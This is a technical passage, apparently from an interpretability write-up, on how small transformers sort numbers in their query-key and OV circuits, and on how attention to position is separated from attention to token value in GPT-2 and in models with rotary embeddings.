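The variety of the gaps therefore matters even when their mean stays the same. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that uniform gaps make sorting easy enough for one head, and weight decay then shrinks the other. Once the second head is too weak to take over a range of its own, it can still make small corrections everywhere, but it fades out if the lists are simpler still. No single variance threshold for a split holds in every case, though. With a mean gap of 3.3, a variance of 6.3 was enough. Their explanation also depends on weight decay, but they did not vary its strength.

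The number of heads matters too. With three heads, trained on the original lists, two split the vocabulary and the third became a suppressor.

The structure a model ends up with also depends on its starting point. When the baseline model continued training on the closely spaced lists, it switched from splitting to suppression. But the suppressing model kept its structure when it continued training on the original lists.

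### Filtering in the QK circuit, choosing in the OV circuit

The QK circuit could give equal attention to all larger numbers, and the OV circuit could then pick out the next one by raising the scores of smaller numbers more. Suppose that the query 5 gives half its attention to 7 and half to 12, and that under full attention the OV circuit would raise the score of 7 by 20 and that of 12 by 15. The output scores are then 10 for 7 and 7.5 for 12, so the model writes 7. This works even though the OV circuit can't compare a key with the query, because the attention pattern has already excluded every number up to 5.

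During a bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained one-head transformers without layer normalisation, with 56-dimensional embeddings and about 15,000 parameters. In one task, the model sorted ten different numbers between 0 and 14. It passed every possible case up to reordering. There are only 3,003 such sets, so it probably saw all of them in training, but the tables show that it still learned a general method. Queries attend only to larger keys, with few exceptions, and each number mainly promotes itself.

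The model produces the same output as one with the next-larger pattern, but if its QK circuit were a pure filter, that circuit would contain no information about closeness. Qi and Zhong's tables don't quite show a pure filter. Among keys larger than the query, the smaller ones tend to get more attention, and keys 6 or more above the query score lower than the query's own number. Ignoring these distant keys does little harm, because with ten numbers out of 15, the next number is never more than 6 away. A gap of exactly 6 occurs in only nine of the 3,003 sets, and the model's highest loss was on one of these, 0 followed by 6 to 14. The QK circuit therefore contains some information about distance, and the choice of the smallest number probably comes from both the QK and OV circuits.

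A pure filter would also become less reliable as the list grows. With ten larger numbers, each would get a tenth of the attention, and the lead of 7 over 12 in the example above would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. Attention that concentrates on the nearest larger number avoids this.

To find out what the QK and OV circuits each contribute in a given model, one could force equal attention on two numbers larger than the current one and see whether the model still predicts the smaller of the two. If it does, the OV circuit can favor the smaller number without any difference in attention.

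### Lists with repeated numbers

The next-larger rule fails if numbers can repeat. For the list 3, 3, 5, the right output after the first 3 is another 3, but the rule gives 5. If the head also attended to keys equal to the query, the model would keep outputting 3, because 3 would stay in the context.

To repeat a number as many times as it appears in the list, a model has to count. Qi and Zhong suggest one rule: repeat the current number unless the larger numbers in the list would fill all the remaining places. In the list 3, 3, 5, 7, three places are left after the first 3 but only two numbers are larger, so the model writes 3 again. Two places are then left for two larger numbers, so it moves on to 5.

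Their second method needs no comparison with the previous number. It computes the entry at place $k$ of the sorted list directly, counting places from 0, as the value of $x$ that maximises

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + \left(k + \tfrac12\right)x$$

where the $a_i$ are the numbers in the list. When $x$ increases by one, the second term gains $k + \tfrac12$, and the sum loses 1 for every list entry that is no larger than $x$. The total therefore rises until more than $k$ entries lie at or below $x$, which happens exactly at the right answer. For the list 3, 3, 5 and $k = 1$, the values at 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 3, 4.5, 4 and 3.5, so the model writes 3. For $k = 2$ they are 5, 7.5, 8 and 8.5, and the total falls again after that, so it writes 5.

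Qi and Zhong found this method in a bidirectional model, in which every position can attend to the whole list. The model writes the sorted numbers at the positions of the unsorted ones, so its queries contain no previously sorted number to compare the keys with. At most positions, attention is nearly equal across the keys 0 to 8. The OV circuit gives each number a curve that peaks at that number, and these curves supply the sum. Attention to a start token increases with the position in the list and supplies the second term. This model sorts with almost no numerical order in its QK circuit, so correct sorting alone isn't evidence that a model's QK circuit has such an order.

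The bidirectional model made no mistakes in the first tests and failed on only two of a million harder lists. One of those lists had one 0 and seven 9s, and the model wrote a 5 in second place. For this list, $f_1(x)$ rises by only 0.5 per step between 0 and 9, so a small error can move the peak. A head that attends to one number and copies it would be unlikely to write a number that isn't in the list.

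The ordinary model, which writes the sorted list after the separator, did worse when numbers could repeat. It sorted 98.6% of random lists correctly and 96.8% of a harder set with many repeats. Given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s. Qi and Zhong think it mixes both methods. Its QK table is fairly even for the numbers 0 to 4, as in the counting method, but partly favours larger keys for 5 to 9, as in the next-larger method. This preference appeared early in training and then partly faded.

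They tested this idea by keeping the query vector the same whatever number the model had just written, which made comparison with that number impossible. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003. This supports their explanation that the comparison is easy to learn first but gets in the way of the counting that repeated numbers require.

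## What changes when a sorting model has a second layer?

One attention layer is enough to sort a list of distinct numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer models on this task to find out whether they would use the second layer, and only some did. All the models sorted perfectly at the training length, but those that used the second layer performed differently from the rest on longer lists.

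Their models sort lists of distinct numbers, usually 16, in the same format as the one-layer sorters. Each layer has one attention head and an MLP. The models have no position embeddings, because a model that relies on absolute positions can't handle lists longer than those it trained on. In early tests, position embeddings also made the learned algorithms harder to interpret. All models saw the same training data in the same order and differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights.

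### Two solutions with the same accuracy

To find out which layers a trained model needs, Gatmiry and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time. No model could sort without its first attention layer, but some still sorted every list without the second, while the rest sorted almost none. They call the former single-stage models and the latter two-stage.

| | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
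| Lists sorted without the second attention layer | all | almost none |
| Keys with over 4% of the first head's attention, at the training length | about 3.6 | about 1.5 |
| The same, on lists 8 times as long | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on lists longer than in training | falls | stays almost perfect |

In a single-stage model, the first head picks out several candidates and later parts of the model select among them, much as in Qi and Zhong's one-layer sorter. In a two-stage model, both heads attend to fewer keys, and the second head is more accurate. At average gaps, it attends most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, versus about 86% for the first.

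### Crowded lists and wide gaps

Longer lists are harder because their numbers lie closer together. With 16 numbers from a vocabulary of 256, the mean gap is about 15. With 128 numbers it is 2, and with all 256 every gap is 1. In a training list of 16, a number's immediate successor is also in the list about 6% of the time, but the chance that a given number starts a run of five consecutive numbers is only roughly 1 in 100,000.

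Gatmiry and colleagues tested models on such runs. They write that single-stage models can't sort a list made up entirely of consecutive numbers, but the results in their appendix are mixed. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the predictions right on a list of 32 consecutive numbers, which is about three errors per list, so the output is usually wrong. Those trained on lists of 64 scored 100% on 64 consecutive numbers. Two-stage models handled runs of every length once their training lists had 12 or more numbers.

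Very large gaps cause a different failure. The test lists for this each had one wide gap, such as no numbers between 40 and 100. Every model handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. This limit was lower for models trained on longer lists, which contain fewer large gaps. Two-stage models usually had a higher limit than single-stage models trained at the same length. Training on longer lists therefore makes a model better at small gaps and worse at large ones.

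### The first layer supplies an upper bound

Every larger number in the list is an upper bound on the next number, because the next number is the smallest of them. If the first head attends to the wrong larger number, it has still narrowed the range that contains the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the second layer uses this information as a hint. To study it, they wrote the second head's score as a function of four tokens:

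| Symbol | Token |
|---|---|
| $z$ | the query token, which is the number the model has just written |
| $x$ | the number that the first head attends to from the query's position |
| $t$ | the key token |
| $y$ | the number that the first head attends to from the key's position |

Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, the score is

$$s(z,x,t,y) = \mathbf{q}(z,x)\,\mathbf{k}(t,y)^T, \qquad \mathbf{q}(z,x) = \text{LN}\big(\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(e_z + v_x))\big)\,W_Q$$

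Here $e_z$ is the embedding of $z$, $v_x$ is the vector that the first head outputs when it attends only to $x$, and LN is layer normalisation. The MLP is in the first layer, and $W_Q$ is the second head's query matrix. The key vector has the same form, with $t$, $y$ and $W_K$ in place of $z$, $x$ and $W_Q$.

The score depends strongly on $x$ but hardly on $y$, because keys between $z$ and $x$ get the high scores. For $z = 250$, averaged over 23 two-stage models, the highest-scoring key usually lay between 250 and $x$ and moved up as $x$ increased, levelling off at about 300. Values of $x$ much larger than $z$ are rare in training, and ignoring them protects the model from skipping past the right number. The pattern also did not hold when $x$ was very close to 250.

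A fixed token-by-token table cannot show this behaviour, because if key 255 scores higher than key 280 for the query 250, it does so in every list. In a two-stage model, which of two keys scores higher can depend on $x$, which depends on the other numbers in the list. A full description needs a separate table for each $x$. For 512 numbers, that is about 134 million scores even without $y$, so Gatmiry and colleagues plotted slices with $z$ fixed.

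The ordinary QK matrix has another problem here, because the second head hardly uses the token embeddings directly. Gatmiry and colleagues gave the second head only the output of the first layer's MLP. In 13 of 15 two-stage models, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.05% and moved less than 1.5% of the attention to other keys on average. The other two models, both with a vocabulary of 1,024, also used other parts of the residual stream. We can still compute the scores from the parameters alone by passing chosen pairs of $z$ and $x$ through the MLP, but they don't split into one table for $z$ and another for $x$ because the MLP is nonlinear.

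The formula assumes that the first head attends to a single number, but real attention is more spread out. When Gatmiry and colleagues split the attention equally among two to four numbers, spaced up to 20 apart, the band of high scores remained. The highest-scoring key followed the smallest of these numbers rather than their average, and this helps with sorting.

### Redirecting the attention

If a head determines the output, forcing it to attend to a different number should change the output. Gatmiry and colleagues tried this on each head of 23 two-stage models, with lists of 32 numbers and a vocabulary of 512. They redirected the first head only along the paths that bypass the second head, so the second head still received its original hint.

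At a gap of 1, success rates varied widely between models, and both interventions worked on the same input about 20% of the time. At a gap of 10, redirecting the first head worked much less often, and at 20 almost never. Redirecting the second head still worked nearly every time.

Removing the second attention layer gave similar results. Most two-stage models could no longer sort whole lists but still predicted the next number correctly when the gap was 1. A minority failed even at this gap, so the way the heads divide the work varies between models. As the gap grows, the first head also attends more to the separator and to numbers the model has already written, neither of which can be the answer.

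These experiments establish which head controls the output at which gap, but the evidence that this division of labour helps with longer lists is correlational. Two-stage models trained on lists of only four numbers varied widely in how well they sorted long lists. The more a model's first head attended to the unsorted list at a gap of 1, the higher its accuracy on lists of 256, with a correlation of 0.77. Models with more concentrated attention in the second layer also did better. Gatmiry and colleagues did not remove the hint while keeping everything else the same, so its contribution to sorting longer lists remains uncertain.

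### What decides which solution a model learns

Small changes to the scale of the initial weights can affect whether a model becomes two-stage. With a vocabulary of 128 and an initial scale (the standard deviation of the random weights) of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. All of them did when only the second layer's scale was raised, to 0.013, and none did when only the first layer's scale was raised, to 0.012.

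Larger initial weights produce larger gradients, so the layer with the larger initial scale probably learns first. If the first layer can already sort by the time the second begins to learn, there is little loss left for the second attention layer to reduce. In single-stage models, the second head almost never attends to the number that the model writes next, which fits this explanation. But when the second layer's initial scale is too large, some two-stage models rely on that layer too heavily and do worse on long lists.

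Changing both scales together has a less regular effect. About half the models become two-stage at very small scales, and almost none do at very large scales. In between, the share rises and falls unpredictably.

Whether a model is two-stage also depends on the difficulty of the task. Nearly all models with a vocabulary of 64 were single-stage, while most with a vocabulary of 512 were two-stage. With the vocabulary fixed at 256, every model was two-stage at an embedding dimension of 32 and none was at 80. A wider embedding helps one head keep the numbers in order, which makes a second head less necessary.

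Four-layer models varied even more. With equal initial scales, each of the 50 models needed two, three or all four attention layers to sort. Lowering the scale of the last three layers produced 14 models that needed only the first. Those 14 again failed on long lists, while all the others succeeded. The four-layer models did not clearly show the mechanism found in two-layer models. The number of keys with substantial attention did not shrink from layer to layer, and the layers did not clearly specialise in different gaps.

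### Extra heads and other tasks

A second head can also fix failures on long lists, even without a second layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, with an embedding dimension of 64, every two-layer model was single-stage, yet all of them sorted long lists. One-layer models with two heads also sorted them, while those with one head failed. Removing either head from the one-layer, two-head models destroyed most of their accuracy, so both heads were in use.

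Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain why the second head helps. The heads may divide the vocabulary between them, as in the one-layer models of Urdshals and Urdshals, which would leave each head fewer numbers to order.

The single-stage solution generalises better when the task is to find the minimum of a list. This task needs only an order signal that favours small numbers, and two-stage models were rare until the vocabulary reached 4,096. The two-stage models did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is more common in longer lists. The single-stage models did worse with repeated numbers, perhaps because many copies of the second-smallest number require a larger margin. Whether a second layer helps therefore depends on which difficult inputs become common as lists grow.

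Gatmiry and colleagues also trained models to pay an amount with coins by repeatedly choosing the largest coin no greater than the amount left. With coins of 1, 5 and 8 and an amount of 14, the remainders are 6, 1 and 0. This search goes in the opposite direction from sorting, where each step finds the next larger number. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to handle longer inputs better, but the two solutions were less clearly separated.

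### Two-layer models that fail on longer lists

In an earlier study, *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) found similar processing in two-layer models that did not generalise well. They trained the models on lists of up to 20 numbers between 1 and 100, then compared the models' residual vectors with each number's embedding and output vector.

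In the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the vector at the separator matched the minimum, 5, after the first attention layer. At 43 in the sorted output, the vector matched both 43 and 78 after the second attention layer, and the final MLP removed the match with 43. The models correctly sorted fewer than 1% of lists of 100 numbers, even with more data or more layers.

Their training lists could contain repeated numbers, so the next-larger rule was not enough. A random list of 100 numbers from this vocabulary contains only about 63 different ones. Also, 80% of the training lists had at most five numbers, and Gatmiry and colleagues found that even two-stage models generalise unevenly when trained on lists that short.

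Training the models to also find the successor of a given number in an unsorted list raised accuracy on lists of 100 to 52.4%. Adding more repetitions to the training data as well raised it to 92.6%. An extra counting task made the models worse, even though sorting repeated numbers requires counting. Awasthi and Gupta suggest that extra tasks help most when they match the method the model already tends to learn.

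They also multiplied the attention scores by a learned factor times the logarithm of the list length. Without the extra task, this raised accuracy on lists of 100 from 0% to 45.2%. The margin that softmax needs also grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors, so overly spread-out attention probably caused part of the original failure.

### Numbers split into digits

In all these models, each number is a single token. If the tokenizer instead splits 349 into the tokens 3, 4 and 9, the QK matrix has only ten rows and ten columns for digits. It can show that the digit 4 scores higher than 3, but not that 402 is larger than 398. The model has to combine information from several tokens to order whole numbers.

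Subtraction requires such a comparison, because the sign of the answer depends on which number is larger. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, derived a method for making it from small trained models. The method compares the digits in each place and records whether the first number's digit is smaller than, larger than or equal to the second's. The leftmost unequal pair determines the sign. For 4172 − 4159, the first two pairs are equal and 7 is larger than 5, so the answer is positive whatever the last digits are.

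The evidence for this comparison is weaker than for the addition method. In models trained on both operations, keeping only the components that Quirke and colleagues had identified preserved about 90% of the accuracy on addition, but between 19% and 66% on subtraction. They report that further analysis closed this gap. They searched for components that attend to both digits of a pair. If a head attends to both digits regardless of their values, its attention scores encode only the digits' positions, and the comparison comes from the head's output and the MLPs.

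Training data also affects whether a model learns to compare all the digits. Two random four-digit numbers differ in their first digit eight times out of nine, so a model could score well by comparing only that digit. To prevent this, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), which trains small transformers to compare and sort multi-digit numbers, uses training sets with equal shares of examples at three levels of closeness.

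Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), an interpretability puzzle, provides a model in which one could study digit order directly. The model has two attention layers and no MLPs, and it finds the largest number in a list of numbers from 0 to 99, each written as a tens token and a ones token. *Mech Interp Puzzles*, the index page for the series, offers the trained weights and code, but neither page gives a solution.

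Simple algebra gives one way such a model could work. In the first layer, each ones digit attends to the tens digit before it and copies it, so its position holds both digits. For a tens digit $a$ and a ones digit $b$, a head in the second layer can then give this position a score of $10a + b$. The numbers 47, 42 and 39 would get scores equal to their values, and the head would attend most to 47. The score is a sum of one term per digit, so it needs no MLP.

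One would look for this method in the weights by building two tables of scores for the second head. The first uses the embeddings of the ones digits as keys, and the second uses the tens digits as the first head copies them, with $W_E W_V W_O$ in place of $W_E$. The scores in both tables should rise steadily with the digit. The tens scores also have to rise more than nine times as steeply as the ones scores, or 39 could score higher than 40.

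Sorting these numbers is harder than finding the largest. Suppose the current number is 45. If the list contains 44 and 46, 46 has to score higher, but with 54 and 56, 54 does. Each pair differs only in the ones digit, which is 4 or 6. A sum of separate terms for the two digits would favour the same ones digit each time, so it would get one pair wrong. A proximity signal has the same problem, because 36 is nearer to 45 than 34 is, while 54 is nearer than 56. Both patterns need the two digits to interact before the head computes its score, for example in an MLP between the attention layers. As with the two-stage models, a table over single tokens would not show the result.

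## How is attention to position told apart from attention to a token's value?

Gatmiry and colleagues left position embeddings out of their sorting models. Most language models encode each token's position, so number tokens are ordered by position as well as by value. When numbers increase from left to right, as in a numbered list, a head that favours later tokens looks the same as a head that favours larger numbers.

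Suppose a text contains the list 3, 7, 8, 20 and then a separator, which is the query. A positional head gives the four places in the list scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, whatever numbers stand there. A numerical head gives the same four scores to the numbers 3, 7, 8 and 20, wherever they stand. Leaving out the separator's attention to itself, the shares are:

| Head and list | 3 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
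| Positional, 3, 7, 8, 20 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| Numerical, 3, 7, 8, 20 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| Positional, 8, 20, 3, 7 | 24% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| Numerical, 8, 20, 3, 7 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |

On the sorted list the two heads are identical. One shuffled list is enough to separate them.

A head may use both a number's value and its position, and separating the two effects takes many shuffles of the list. If the score is the sum of a value part and a position part, averaging each number's score over all orders gives the value part, and averaging the scores at each position gives the position part, both up to a constant. Anything left over is an interaction between the two, as when a head favours 20 only at the start of the list. Averaging scores is better than averaging attention shares, because the shares also depend on the competing keys.

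In a sorting model, shuffling the input isn't enough to tell attention to position from attention to value, because the output is always in ascending order. Once the model has written 3, 5, 7, the token before 7 is also the next smaller number. A previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the query, would look like a head that finds the next smaller number. One can separate the two by feeding the model a wrong output such as 5, 3, 7 and checking whether 7 attends to 3, the previous token, or to 5, the next smaller number.

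### Four tables instead of one

We can also separate the two orderings in the weights. In GPT-2 and other models with learned position embeddings, each place $i$ in the text has its own vector $p_i$, which the model adds to the token's embedding. Take a query token with embedding $e_a$ at place $i$ and a key token with embedding $e_b$ at place $j$, and write $M$ for $W_Q W_K^T / \sqrt{d_{head}}$. Leaving out layer normalisation, the first-layer score is

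$$(e_a + p_i)\,M\,(e_b + p_j)^T = e_a M e_b^T + e_a M p_j^T + p_i M e_b^T + p_i M p_j^T$$

Each term has its own table. With $W_P$ for the matrix of position embeddings, the tables are:

| Part | Table | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Token-token | $W_E M W_E^T$ | numerical order or proximity (this is the ordinary QK matrix) |
| Token-position | $W_E M W_P^T$ | places that a particular query token favours |
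| Position-token | $W_P M W_E^T$ | key tokens that the head favours from a particular place |
| Position-position | $W_P M W_P^T$ | attention to the previous token, nearby tokens or the first token |

Huang and colleagues compute the same four tables when they translate small GPT-2-style models into programs. The position-position table is the easiest to plot. GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions, so the table has only about a million entries.

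With queries down the side, attention to the previous token appears as a bright stripe one below the diagonal, so row 5 has its highest score in column 4. Attention to nearby tokens appears as a broad band that fades with distance from the diagonal. Attention to the first token appears as a single bright column on the left. This column can be ambiguous because many models begin every text with the same special token, so the first position and that token always occur together. Only moving the special token shows which of them attracts the attention.

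Entries above the diagonal have no effect, since a token can't attend to later ones. A head can therefore attend to the previous token without any stripe. Suppose the position part gives places 1 to 5 scores of 1 to 5, and the query at place 5 subtracts 3 from the score of its own token. Place 4 then scores highest. Some early heads in GPT-2 small work roughly like this. They favour later places and give low scores to keys that match the query token, so they have trouble attending to the previous token when it is the same as the current one.

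The low scores for matching keys appear as a dark diagonal in the token-token table. This diagonal can be mistaken for a sign of numerical order, because the next-larger pattern also has one. In a head of this kind, however, the diagonal helps the head attend to the previous token and is unrelated to the size of numbers.

The split into four parts is also not unique. Adding a constant vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves all the sums unchanged but moves scores between tables. If all position embeddings share a component $c$, and $c M e_b^T$ rises with the key's number, the head has an order signal that does not appear in the token-token table.

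A simple way to separate attention to position from attention to a token's value is to move the average position embedding into the token embeddings. Gross and colleagues did this for the keys of their maximum-finding models. The query is always in the last position, so they added that position's embedding to the query's token embeddings instead. This left only a 64-by-64 table for tokens and a 64-by-4 table for positions, and the position table was negligible.

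A comparison of the parts in another model should be based on how much each varies across a query's keys, since only this variation affects the attention pattern.

We again have to assume a typical scale because of layer normalisation. In a post on GPT-2's position embeddings, Gibson (2025) found that their lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, so a single scale is a reasonable approximation for most of the text, but less so at the beginning.

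For later layers, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the residual vectors into a positional part and a context part, which again gives four terms. In the heads it examines, attention to neighbouring tokens comes mainly from the position-position term, while attention to an identical token, or to the token after it, comes from the context-context term.

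### Why GPT-2's positions form a helix

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position embeddings with 768 entries each, but Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions explain about 90% of their variance. Plotted in these dimensions, the positions lie along a helix, with position 0 as an outlier. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models compared had a clear helix, and the largest, GPT-2 XL, had a much less regular one. In OpenAI's versions, the first 100 positions partly use other directions.

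Yedidia left open why training produces a helix. Readers plausibly suggested in the comments that it is because a helix looks the same from every point, so the same rotation and shift take any position to the one before it. Fixed query weights can therefore match each position with its predecessor, just as a rotation on a circle can match each number with its successor.

The token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so a head can read position with little interference from the token. The two mixed tables can still be large because $M$ can connect a position direction on the query side with a token direction on the key side.

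### Rotary embeddings: one table for each distance

Newer language models mostly don't add position embeddings. Many instead use rotary embeddings (RoPE), which build position into the attention score by rotating the query and key vectors. The model divides each vector into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. Some pairs rotate further per position than others.

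If both tokens move ten places to the right, their vectors turn by the same additional angle, and their dot product doesn't change. The score therefore depends only on the distance $\Delta = i - j$ between query and key:

$$s = \frac{x_q W_Q \, R_\Delta \, W_K^T x_k^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Here $R_\Delta$ rotates every pair by $\Delta$ times its speed. For the first layer, this gives a separate QK matrix for each distance:

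$$\text{QK matrix}_\Delta = \frac{W_E W_Q \, R_\Delta \, W_K^T W_E^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

At distance 0, this is the ordinary table. A text of 8,000 tokens uses 8,000 tables, one for each distance, and each query has one score from the table for each distance it can attend to.

Because a query's keys come from different tables, row centring now has to subtract a single mean for each query token, taken over all the distances under study. Centring each table separately would remove a head's preference for nearby tokens. Averaging the centred entries over the number tokens at each distance gives the positional part, and averaging them over distances for each number gives the numerical part, as in the shuffling example.

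Softmax cancels key biases in a model without rotary embeddings. Rotary embeddings rotate the bias by a different angle at each position, so its contribution varies with distance, and a head can use it to attend by position alone.

### Reading the score by frequency

The sum over pairs shows where the dependence on distance comes from. For pair $r$, let $|q_r|$ and $|k_r|$ be the lengths of the query's and key's points in the plane, $\varphi_r$ the angle between them at distance 0, and $g_r$ the speed of rotation. Then

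$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \sum_{r=1}^{d_{head}/2} |q_r|\,|k_r|\,\cos(g_r \Delta + \varphi_r)$$

In the standard version, the speeds fall from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000. The fastest pair completes a turn in just over six tokens and the slowest in about 60,000.

A fast pair can single out the previous token. With $g = 1$ and $\varphi = -1$, the cosine is 1 at distance 1 and 0.54 at distances 0 and 2, but it is also 0.96 at distance 7. A second pair with $g = 0.5$ and $\varphi = -0.5$ also peaks at distance 1 but gives −0.99 at distance 7, so together the pairs favour the previous token. A slow pair doesn't help, because its cosine hardly differs between neighbouring tokens.

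An order signal has the opposite requirements. Suppose a single pair gives key $k$ a score of $k$ at distance 0, so that its score at distance $\Delta$ is $k\cos(g\Delta)$. At the fastest rotation speed, $g = 1$, the cosine at distance 3 is −0.99, so keys 8 and 20 score −7.9 and −19.8, which reverses their ranking. At $g = 1/10{,}000$, the same keys still score 7.96 and 19.9 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A usable order signal should therefore be in the slow pairs. Even at this slow speed, the ranking reverses beyond about 15,700 tokens, where the cosine becomes negative.

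Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found this division between fast and slow pairs in Google's Gemma 7B. For each speed, they measured the average lengths of the query and key points. The product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can add to or subtract from the score. Over ten Shakespeare quotations, the slow pairs had the largest lengths in every layer. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for using the fast pairs. One attended to the query's own token and the other to the previous token.

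These lengths can mislead because they are only an upper limit on each pair's contribution. A slow pair may add a large amount that is nearly the same for every key, which barely changes the softmax output. Plotting each pair's contribution and checking how much it varies across the keys is a better way to find out what moves the attention.

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without position encoding can't produce an exact previous-token pattern. If a text repeats a single token, all its keys are identical and get equal scores. With rotary embeddings, a head can produce the pattern by using the same key vector for every token and a query vector rotated by one position. Gemma's positional heads closely resemble this construction.

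Their results also contradict the common explanation that rotary embeddings are useful because they make scores fall with distance. For any query and any distance, there is a key vector whose score is highest at exactly that distance. According to *LLM Biases* (2026), when two identical keys are at different distances, which one scores higher depends on the angles $\varphi_r$ as well as the distances. Placing the same number at two distances is therefore a good test of position, but it has to be repeated with other numbers and queries.

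Some heads combine position and content. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the start of the text. It uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe one place back. Barbero and colleagues suspect that it uses slow pairs to attend to the start token.

Slow pairs don't carry content perfectly either, because any rotation misaligns the vectors if the text is long enough. Llama 3 reduced the problem by slowing the slowest pairs further. Barbero and colleagues instead trained two-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate. This slightly improved the models' predictions on held-out text. In such a model, part of the QK matrix is the same at every distance, so an order signal in that part couldn't reverse with distance.

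Reading a rotary model's weights requires knowing which vector entries form a pair. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) points out that the original method pairs neighbouring entries, while Llama and Qwen2 pair each entry in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. Using the wrong pairing produces an incorrect table without raising an error.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

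In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for positional heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They selected heads that give at least 10% of their attention to the token a fixed number of places back, averaged over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. All three models had such heads for distances below five.

They then replaced the prompts with random tokens, which removes any link between a token's value and its place. Most of the heads kept more than half of their attention to the chosen distance, and many attended to it more than before. This stronger form of the shuffling test shows that the pattern doesn't depend on meaningful text. But the 10% threshold is low, so a selected head may still direct much of its attention by content.

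The pattern in these heads arises partly because, before rotation, the query vectors, the key vectors or both point in nearly the same direction for all tokens and vary little in length. If both sets are nearly constant, so are the lengths and angles in the sum over pairs, and only the distance can change the score much. In the first layer of Qwen, Cheng and colleagues attribute the common direction to large bias terms. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, it comes from a component that all token embeddings share.

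Ruling out a numerical ranking requires nearly constant keys as well as nearly constant queries, since a pure order signal also has the same query vector for every token. Even then, small differences in length could matter if the scores are large, so it is worth checking the number tokens separately.

To test the role of the frequencies, Cheng and colleagues stopped the rotation of six pairs at a time. Attention to the chosen distance fell most when they stopped fast pairs, less with medium-speed pairs, and least with slow ones. Attention to a broader band of distances probably needs slower pairs. *AdaRoPE* (2026) trained one-head models to report whether a certain token lay within a given window, and wider windows were associated with lower frequencies.

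### Shuffling as a measurement

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) use the shuffling test to define positional and symbolic attention. A head acts positionally on an input if rearranging the keys leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each key keeps its score wherever it moves.

A head can provably attend by position alone and also by token value alone only if its attention is uniform, apart from the query's attention to itself. The variance of the scores is at most the sum of two averages: the mean squared change in the score at a fixed position when the keys move, and the mean squared change in a fixed key's score when that key moves. If both averages are zero, all the scores are equal. For the positional head in the list example, the variance is 1.25, and the two averages are 0 and 2.5.

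To test language models, Urrutia and colleagues wrote prompts that give 256 people a favourite colour each and then ask about one of them. They divided each prompt into blocks, swapped pairs of blocks, and measured whether attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the text (symbolic). In Gemma-2 2B, early heads were mostly positional and later ones more symbolic. When they split the heads by frequency, slow dimension pairs acted symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures because their attention was nearly uniform, so a high positional score is weak evidence of attention to position unless the head also favours some places over others.

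A symbolic head is not necessarily numerical. It may attend to a particular name or colour, and its attention would still move with the token. Finding an order signal requires putting different numbers in the same position and checking whether the attention scores rise with their values.

Urrutia and colleagues also trained small one-layer models with a single rotation speed. Models with slow rotation failed to retrieve the symbol at a given place, and models with fast rotation failed to retrieve the number attached to a given symbol. A third task asked for the last of several occurrences of a symbol, which requires both abilities. No single speed was enough, but two were if one was zero and the other was not too fast. The pair of dimensions that doesn't rotate can find the matching symbols, and the rotating pair can favour the latest one.

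## Do language models compare counts and numbers in their query-key circuits?

The sorting models compare numbers that appear as tokens, but language models sometimes have to compare quantities that aren't written in the text. For example, to predict the line breaks in an old email with lines of at most 50 characters, a model needs both the current line's length so far and the maximum line length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku compares these two lengths in the query-key circuits of a few attention heads. This is the strongest evidence so far of a proximity signal in a large language model. For written numbers, such as years, the evidence suggests that the comparison happens in other parts of the network.

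### Counting the characters in a line

In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Tokens don't come with character counts, and the model has to infer the line width from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. From the third line on, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

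The character count here is the number of characters since the last newline. Averaging the model's residual vectors in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 vectors that lie along a curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variance, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, but as the counts move apart, the similarity falls below zero and then rises again, because the model packs many points into few dimensions.

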